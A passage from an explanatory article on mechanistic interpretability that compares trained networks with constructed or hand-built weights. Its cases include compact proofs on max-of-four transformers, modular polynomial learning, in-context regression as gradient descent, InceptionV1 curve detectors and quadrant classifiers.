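Wu and colleagues then examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many of them didn't fit the explanation. Some lacked units for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same throughout a circuit varied from unit to unit, and these networks also had a higher loss and larger weights. The average bound was 91.7 per cent among the 55 networks with neither defect. Wu and colleagues found this gap in the explanation through the failed proofs, since all 100 networks had passed the looser tests for representations and cosets.

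A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it, because a step of the proof may be looser than necessary. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reverse is true of interventions like those in the coset work, which can refute an explanation but give only weak evidence for one that passes. They repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before.

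### Compact proofs

These guarantees are examples of compact proofs, introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A proof of this kind has two parts: a general argument that a certain computation on a network's weights always gives a lower bound on the network's performance, and a record of that computation for one particular network. The record is much longer than the argument, so the number of steps in the computation measures the length of the proof. The proof is compact if the computation takes far fewer steps than running the network on every input.

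Their networks were small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are nearly 17 million possible inputs. The explanation is simple: the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this explanation into 102 ways of proving a bound and tried them on 151 trained networks. Three of them show the trade-off:

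| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| also use the explanation of how attention works | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, but the bound drops by a quarter because the explanation describes the attention head only approximately.

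A simpler explanation therefore gives a shorter proof, and a more accurate one gives a tighter bound at the same length. For example, the third proof uses a trick to combine its error terms. Without that trick, the bound is only 34.9 per cent for about the same number of operations. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations that researchers have found by any other method.

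A compact proof resembles the interventions that replace part of a network with zero or its average, except that the proof replaces everything unexplained with the values that would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues identify this worst-case treatment as the main obstacle to applying compact proofs to larger networks. When small, patternless errors pass through several parts of a network, the proof has to assume the worst combination at each step, and the bound can become useless even though the actual errors are tiny.

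### Bounding the error of the hidden layer

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to modular addition. They trained transformers with constant attention to add modulo 59, the setting in which Zhong and colleagues had found the pizza algorithm. They asked how the 512 ReLU units turn waves in half the summed angle into waves in the full angle. In their main network, each unit's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase, as the phase condition requires when both inputs share weights.

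Their idea is to treat the sum over hidden units as an approximate integral. With $w=2\pi k/p$, one can show that

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl[\cos\Bigl(\frac{w(m+n)}{2}+\varphi\Bigr)\Bigr]\cos(wq+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac23\cos w(m+n-q).$$

The right-hand side is the wave that performs the addition. The integral covers a continuous range of phases, but each of the network's units supplies the integrand's value at only one phase. The units are like the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. A unit's phase sets its rectangle's position, and the size of its weights sets the width.

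This picture gives an error bound. For the absolute-value part of ReLU, which is the part that combines the two numbers, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so over a rectangle of width $v$ centred on its phase, the area is off by at most $v^2/2$. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the units, and the total holds for every pair of inputs and every answer. Yip and colleagues add a term for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases. The table gives the errors relative to the average size of the integral:

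| Frequency | Actual error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are more than ten times too loose. Gaps between rectangles in one place partly cancel overlaps in another, but the proof leaves this out because Yip and colleagues could not compute the cancellation efficiently. They count any bound below 1 as meaningful, but such a bound limits the error in part of the hidden layer's output and does not prove that any single sum is right. An error of 0.5 at each frequency would be enough to change many answers.

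In 100 of the 151 trained networks, each unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total. The actual errors were below 0.1 for 82 per cent of those frequencies, and the median bound was 0.40.

The analysis of the main frequencies was also incomplete. The pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variance in the main network's logits, but the clock formula explained 98 per cent. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in most units, which has double the frequency of the main wave and helps the pizza algorithm handle opposite pairs. This wave adds a term proportional to $-\cos w(m-n)\cos w(m+n-q)$ to the logits. The analysis described the main waves accurately but missed this part of the computation, which opposite pairs depend on.

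### High accuracy without the right features

On some polynomials, a network can reach high test accuracy while its test loss also stays high. Gromov trained his network on $n^2+m^2+nm$ with 73 per cent of the pairs, and it reached about 97 per cent accuracy on the rest. But the test loss stayed far above the training loss, whereas the two eventually come together on addition. He concluded that the network had not learned all the right features. It reached 100 per cent accuracy only when he trained it on more than 95 per cent of the pairs.

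A network trained on 90 per cent of the pairs for $n^3+nm^2+m$ never rose above 1 per cent accuracy on the rest, which is what guessing among 97 answers would give. Power and colleagues had already found that transformers fail on this polynomial.

Such a gap can exist even at perfect accuracy. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, a network trained on $(4n_1+n_2^2)^3$ modulo 23 was correct on every test pair, but its test loss was 44 times its training loss, so its outputs were much closer to the indicator on the training pairs.

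### Networks assembled from constructed parts

Training may fail on a polynomial even when we know how to build a network that computes it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives a recipe for polynomials such as

$$2n_1^4n_2+n_1^2n_2^2+3n_1n_2^3 .$$

A constructed multiplication network computes each of the three products, and a constructed addition network combines them with the coefficients 2, 1 and 3. Each multiplication network has 500 hidden units. The addition network has 2,000 and uses cubing as its activation because there are three terms.

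Between the two stages, a softmax turns each product's logits into probabilities. It is sharp enough that nearly all the probability goes to the highest logit, which matters because the addition network is meant to take one-hot inputs. If its first input were half 3 and half 5, the useful part of its output would have two peaks of half the height, one for each possible sum.

The assembled networks got every pair right for three polynomials of this kind, both modulo 97 and modulo 23. According to the paper, neither two-layer networks nor transformers learn any of these polynomials by training.

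These networks also answer correctly, although their outputs are not close to the indicator. Their squared error is about 0.0077 for $p=97$, which is three quarters of the error from outputting 0 everywhere, and about 0.01 for $p=23$. Both errors are what we would expect if the right answer scored about 0.75 instead of 1 and every logit carried noise of about 0.084. The average gap between the right answer's logit and any other would then be over six times the noise in the difference between two logits, which explains the perfect accuracy.

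The assembled network has a different shape from the networks that failed, with two hidden layers and a softmax between them. It therefore doesn't show that Gromov's network, with its single hidden layer, has a comparable solution that training overlooks. A single layer of squaring units can certainly represent any of these functions, because two units are enough to store one answer:

$$(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2=4xy .$$

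If $x$ is 1 only for one particular first number and $y$ is 1 only for one particular second number, this expression is zero for every other pair. With $2p^2$ units, or 18,818 for $p=97$, a network can therefore store any table, including a random one, so the existence of weights that fit the table is no reason to expect generalisation. The assembled network has 3,500 hidden units and follows a rule instead of storing the table.

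### Which polynomials training can learn

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes a dividing line. According to its hypothesis, a two-layer network trained on part of the pairs reaches 100 per cent on the others if the polynomial has the form

$$h\bigl(g_1(n_1)+g_2(n_2)\bigr)\bmod p ,$$

where each of the three functions takes a single number. A stronger version extends this to transformers and deeper networks that have had no earlier training. As worded, the hypothesis says only which polynomials networks learn, but the paper also uses it to separate them from those that networks don't learn.

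To test it, the paper compares polynomials of this form with slightly altered ones. The networks had 5,000 hidden units and trained on half the pairs. They got all the training pairs right in every case.

| Polynomial | Test accuracy, $p=97$ | Test accuracy, $p=23$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(4n_1+n_2^2)^3$ | 100% | 100% |
| $(4n_1+n_2^2)^3+n_1n_2$ | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| $(2n_1+3n_2)^4$ | 100% | 100% |
| $(2n_1+3n_2)^4-n_1^2$ | 3.93% | 7.17% |
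| $(5n_1^3+2n_2^4)^2$ | 100% | 100% |
| $(5n_1^3+2n_2^4)^2-n_2$ | 72.32% | 2.64% |

The network probably reached the 72 per cent in the last row by storing its training examples and learning which values of $n_1$ give the same answers, without learning the polynomial. Modulo 97, every nonzero cube has three cube roots, and this polynomial depends on $n_1$ only through its cube. Nearly every test pair therefore has the same $n_2$ and the same answer as two other pairs. Since half of all pairs were in the training set, at least one of those two was there 75 per cent of the time. A network using this method would score about 74 per cent. Modulo 23, every number has only one cube root, so there are no such matching pairs, and accuracy is no better than guessing.

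The paper counts multiplication as having the form required by the hypothesis, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. But these logarithms add modulo $p-1$ and are undefined at zero, so multiplication does not strictly fit the form, even though networks learn it.

Which polynomials a network can learn also depends on the amount of data. Gromov's $n^2+m^2+nm$ is not written in the required form, but his network still reached 100 per cent accuracy when trained on more than 95 per cent of the pairs. The experiments in the table all used half the pairs, so they don't show whether the failures would persist with more. The paper does not prove the hypothesis, and says a proof would require a rigorous classification of modular polynomials and a better understanding of which solutions training favours.

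## Applying the test outside modular arithmetic

Modular addition suits this test unusually well because a formula gives exact weights, which researchers can check on every input. They have made similar comparisons on tasks that lack one or both of these advantages.

### One step of gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer can often learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied this on linear regression in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Each prompt contained ten examples, each with an input $x_i$ of ten numbers and a result $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The ten coefficients in $w$ were hidden and different for every prompt. The transformer then had to predict $w\cdot x$ for a new input $x$.

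One way to estimate the coefficients is to start with all of them at zero and take a single step of gradient descent. With $N$ examples and learning rate $\eta$, the prediction is then

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

Each example contributes its result, weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. An attention layer can compute the same sum. Von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, which omits the softmax of an ordinary transformer. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers in $x_i$ followed by $y_i$, the layer adds

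$$W_{PV}\sum_i e_i\,\bigl(e_i^{\top}W_{KQ}\,e\bigr)$$

to the list $e$ for the new input, whose last entry starts at 0. For inputs of two numbers, the constructed matrices are:

```
    W_KQ               W_PV

  1   0   0          0   0    0
  0   1   0          0   0    0
  0   0   0          0   0  -η/N
```

The first matrix compares only the inputs, and the second copies only the results. The last entry then holds $-\hat y$, and a final step reverses the sign.

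This is not a very good way to do regression. Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with result 2 and (1, 1) with result 5, so the coefficients are 2 and 3. For the new input (0, 1), the sum is 5 and the right answer is 3. For (1, 0), the sum is 7 and the right answer is 2. No single learning rate gives both right answers. At the sizes von Oswald and colleagues used, even the best learning rate removes only about half of the squared error, although ten noiseless examples determine the ten coefficients exactly.

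The comparison is more informative here because the constructed layer makes mistakes, and the trained layer has to make the same ones to match it. Two networks that always answer correctly will give the same outputs however they compute them.

On 10,000 new prompts, the trained and constructed layers made almost identical predictions, and the coefficients those predictions implied were almost identical too. Both layers got worse in the same way when the inputs or coefficients were larger than in training. Von Oswald and colleagues also applied each layer repeatedly, though the trained layer had not been used this way in training. Both diverged, because a step that is best on average is too long for some prompts. With every step shortened to three quarters of its length, both reduced the error at the same rate.

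### Averaging trained and constructed weights

Similar outputs can come from different weights, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. They first had to correct for scale, because the layer computes the same function if the trained $W_{KQ}$ is four times the constructed one and the trained $W_{PV}$ is a quarter of it. Averaging the trained and constructed matrices would then give 2.5 and 0.625 times the constructed ones, making the predictions 56 per cent too large. They therefore divided the trained $W_{KQ}$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the trained $W_{PV}$ by the same number.

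After this correction, a layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either layer alone. Plots of the matrices also look the same. For inputs of ten numbers, the two matrices have 121 entries that can affect the answer, and the constructed layer uses only 11 of them, so the match is unlikely to be an accident.

The plots are stronger evidence than the averaging. Near the lowest possible loss, halving a small deviation cuts its effect on the loss to about a quarter, so an average can perform well even if the trained weights are somewhat inaccurate.

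The match is weaker in deeper networks. Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of gradient steps, so von Oswald and colleagues changed the construction. In their variant, GD++, each layer also transforms the inputs by

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most. If $XX^{\top}$ has strengths of 1 and 4 in two directions and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the strengths become 0.81 and 1.44. One learning rate then suits both directions better.

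GD++ matched the behaviour of a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, and averaging the weights worked too. For five layers with separate weights, the researchers had to tune ten numbers, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss for most random starts. The researchers suspect that the layers' scales depend on one another in ways their correction misses. Since they also designed GD++ after seeing plain gradient descent fall short, the five-layer result is weaker evidence than the single-layer one.

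### Why a single layer learns this step

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that one gradient step is the best that a single layer of linear attention can do. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, whereas von Oswald and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from a fixed range.

They first show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's coefficients and those of ridge regression, the best possible predictor for this task when the results contain noise. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix that depends on the examples, which the layer can't do because it can only multiply and add. The closest it can get is one gradient step with a particular learning rate.

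Without noise, the formula for the learning rate simplifies. With $N$ examples and $d$ coefficients, the best factor in front of the sum is $1/(N+d+1)$, and the step removes a fraction $N/(N+d+1)$ of the squared error. For ten coefficients, that fraction is 48 per cent with ten examples and 90 per cent with a hundred.

The theory also predicts when the match should change. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which scales the directions differently. But if the outputs come from a random neural network instead of a linear rule, the best layer still takes one gradient step towards a linear fit. Finding this algorithm in a trained layer therefore doesn't show that the algorithm suits the data, because it may only be the best the layer can do.

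Training does not necessarily find the best weights. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues (2023) independently proved nearly the same result about the best weights, and Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that gradient flow reaches them. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues showed mainly that repeated steps of this kind are points where the loss is flat, which need not be its minimum. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites work in which the course of learning differed markedly depending on whether $W_{KQ}$ was trained as one matrix or as two separate factors.

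These results do not show that large language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the earlier experiments trained networks specifically for in-context learning, whereas language models acquire the ability from ordinary text. They compared in-context learning in LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, with gradient descent on the same examples. The two processes changed the model's output probabilities differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples. In the constructed layer, the order cannot matter because the layer adds up the examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

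### A different construction for regression

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, constructed a transformer that calculates the exact solution instead of approaching it in steps. His task has one input variable, a slope and an intercept. The least-squares prediction for a new input $u$ is

$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and results, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is their covariance with the results.

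Dividing by $V$ is difficult because linear attention can only multiply and add. Hagiwara does it with layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean from a list of values and divides by their standard deviation. The first layer of his construction subtracts the averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The second produces $V$, $-V$ and two tiny numbers proportional to $C$. The standard deviation of these four values is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so normalising them divides $C$ by $V$.

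He then trained ten transformers of the same shape, with the least-squares prediction as the target and a penalty that pushes unneeded output weights towards zero. If a network divides in the predicted way, one over the standard deviation in its second layer should rise and fall with $1/V$. He measured this correlation on 1,000 new prompts of 50 examples each:

| Run | Correlation | Average squared error, in hundred-thousandths |
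|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 30.7 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 26.9 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 317.6 |

Only two of the ten runs have a correlation above 0.9, and runs 6 and 10 predict slightly better than run 5 despite much lower correlations. All the networks must still adjust for $V$ somehow, because a network that used a fixed number in its place would have an error of about 4,000 on this scale. Two gradient steps on the slope, with well-chosen learning rates, would leave an error of about 400, and only the worst run has an error close to that. So most of the networks do better than two gradient steps, but this measurement doesn't show how. They may divide by a quantity that depends on $V$ in a more complicated way.

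Hagiwara examined only run 1 in detail. Its output follows the least-squares formula almost perfectly, but the low error had already shown that. The more useful question is where in the network each part of the answer comes from. The constructed network reads the whole answer from one value at the last position. In the trained network, one value dominates, but fifty others contribute:

| Term in the answer | Constructed: the one value | Trained: the main value | Trained: the fifty others |
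|---|---|---|---|
| $\bar y$ | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| $(C/V)\,u$ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $(C/V)\,\bar x$ | −1 | −0.24 | −0.76 |

The slope comes from one place, as in the construction, but the intercept mostly comes from elsewhere. Both parts of the trained output also contain terms that aren't in the formula, such as $\bar y/V$, but these cancel when the network adds the two parts. Hagiwara attributes these differences to many sets of weights giving the same output, and otherwise considers his construction valid. The match is much looser than the one von Oswald and colleagues found for a single layer. It shows that training can produce the predicted division, but not that it usually does.

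### Curve detectors set by hand

Nobody has a formula for the right answer in image recognition, so researchers can only construct weights from a description of what a unit seems to do. The best-known attempt involves the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. These units respond to curved edges in a particular orientation.

*Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, explains the choice of curves. Researchers disagreed about whether the units of image networks stand for meaningful properties of images, but most accepted that the first layer often contains edge detectors, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Artificial curves are also easy to generate, so researchers can test a unit on as many as they like.

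In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from InceptionV1's weights how the network builds curve detectors out of lines and edges. They then used the main ideas to write a short program that filled in the weights of a new network, with hundreds of units across five layers, without copying them from the original.

In a simplified example, such a unit can detect an arc that is highest in the middle by giving a weight of 1 to detectors for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It gives a weight of −1 to detectors for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right. The arc then scores 3, a straight level line scores 1, and the same arc upside down scores −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

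The handmade and natural detectors responded in approximately the same way to synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations. However, the handmade detectors perform less well on colours and textures. We therefore can't infer from the agreement on clean synthetic curves how well the classifier would work if the handmade units replaced its own.

The colour problem also shows how this case differs from modular addition, where low accuracy exposed the faulty formula for $(m+n)^2$. "Detects curves" doesn't define a correct output for each image, such as how strongly a unit should respond to a faint red curve on a green background. If the natural unit responds to that curve and the handmade one doesn't, the description may be incomplete, or the natural unit may also do something besides detecting curves. The handmade network can be judged only against the trained one, so no independent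 check can distinguish between these explanations.

Single units may not be the right things to compare. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, including its curve detectors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gorton found that at least some units that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. A handmade copy of only the obvious detectors could miss what these units contribute.

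### Hand-built and trained classifiers that do not match

A simple classification task provides a known solution to compare against, but it creates another problem. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses networks that classify points $(x, y)$ by quadrant. The hand-built network has two hidden layers of four ReLU units. The first layer has one unit each for positive $x$, negative $x$, positive $y$ and negative $y$. The second layer has one unit per quadrant, which adds the two matching values and subtracts 1.25 times the other two.

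For the point (1, 2), the first-layer units for positive $x$ and positive $y$ have the values 1 and 2. The second-layer unit for the upper right quadrant gets 3, the one for the upper left gets 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, and the other two get 0. The network classifies every point not on a boundary correctly. A trained network of the same shape classified 99.7 per cent of 1,000 test points correctly.

Bleher compared the networks by how their hidden units depend on one another. He moved the input until a unit's value fell to zero, rather than setting the unit to zero directly, and checked which other units changed. For example, moving the input from (1, 2) to (0, 2) switches off the unit for positive $x$. The upper right unit falls from 3 to 2, the upper left unit rises from 0.75 to 2, and the unit for positive $y$ stays at 2.

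If suppressing unit A reliably changes unit B over 128 inputs from one quadrant, the ordered pair (A, B) counts as a connected group. A triple (A, B, C) counts if suppressing A and B together changes C and the pairs (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C) already count. Larger groups follow the same rule, and every single unit counts as a group of one. In topology, such groups are called simplices. The table gives their total number for each quadrant:

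| Quadrant | Hand-built | Trained | Untrained, three random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper right | 22 | 24 | 10, 48, 100 |
| upper left | 22 | 220 | 8, 370, 419 |
| lower left | 22 | 132 | 20, 38, 62 |
| lower right | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |

The hand-built network has no group of more than three units, while the trained one has groups of up to five. These larger groups don't show that training produced a more intricate way of solving the task. Networks with random weights (last column) classify no better than chance, yet they have larger counts than the trained network in five of twelve cases. Bleher therefore says that the number and size of the groups don't show that the structure was learned.

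The counts also exaggerate the differences, because every ordering of a group counts separately. If five units all affect one another, they contribute 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 groups. A single set of five units could therefore account for most of Bleher's largest count for a trained network, which was 365 for a network with only three units in its first layer.

The hand-built network is probably unusual. Each of its first-layer units depends on only one coordinate, so changing the input to switch one unit off can leave others unchanged. Random weights mix the coordinates, so almost any change to the input affects several units. In the trained network, two of the four first-layer units depend on both coordinates.

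The measure can also miss the main step of a computation. The hand-built unit for the upper right quadrant combines "positive $x$" and "positive $y$", but the three units do not form a group because the "positive $x$" and "positive $y$" units do not affect each other. A group of three also does not prove a joint effect, because Bleher's test does not compare suppressing two units together with suppressing each one alone.

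The mismatch with the hand-built weights is weak evidence about what the trained network computes, because those weights are one of many solutions and there was no specific reason to expect training to find them. For modular addition, by contrast, theories of training predict single-frequency waves.

### Periodic number features in language models

Researchers have also found periodic features for numbers in large language models, which learned addition as part of their general training on text. There is no full set of constructed weights to compare with these models' trained weights, but researchers can still work out how a model could use such features.

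A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same height at 7, 17 and 27, so a number's position in the cycle depends only on its last digit. To add 36 and 57, a network could add their angles on this wave, 216 and 252 degrees. The sum is 468 degrees, which is the same angle as 108 degrees and represents a last digit of 3. On a wave that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles are 129.6 and 205.2 degrees, and their sum represents 93.

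The slower wave alone would be enough for sums below 100, but only with great precision. If it gives the answer 93 a score of 1, 92 and 94 score 0.998. Adding the faster wave raises the score of 93 to 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 83, 92, 94 and 103, get about 1.81. Since both waves repeat after 100, larger sums such as 70 + 80 also need some way to tell 50 from 150.

This sketch covers only the features and the arithmetic. It doesn't specify the weights a language model would use to combine the waves, so it can't distinguish rival algorithms. The small transformers trained on modular addition also have circular number features, yet researchers still disagree about how these networks use those features. The same input waves would also work for subtraction.

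Periodic features could arise without any arithmetic. Round numbers and prices ending in 9 tend to appear in particular contexts, so representing the last digit may help a language model predict text. Finding these features is therefore evidence of how a model represents numbers, but only weak evidence of how it adds them.

An intervention could provide better evidence. If a model combines the two waves in this way, turning only the faster wave of one input by 36 degrees should make it output 94 instead of 93 for 36 + 57. If the output stays the same, the model either doesn't use that wave for the sum or has another way of finding the last digit.
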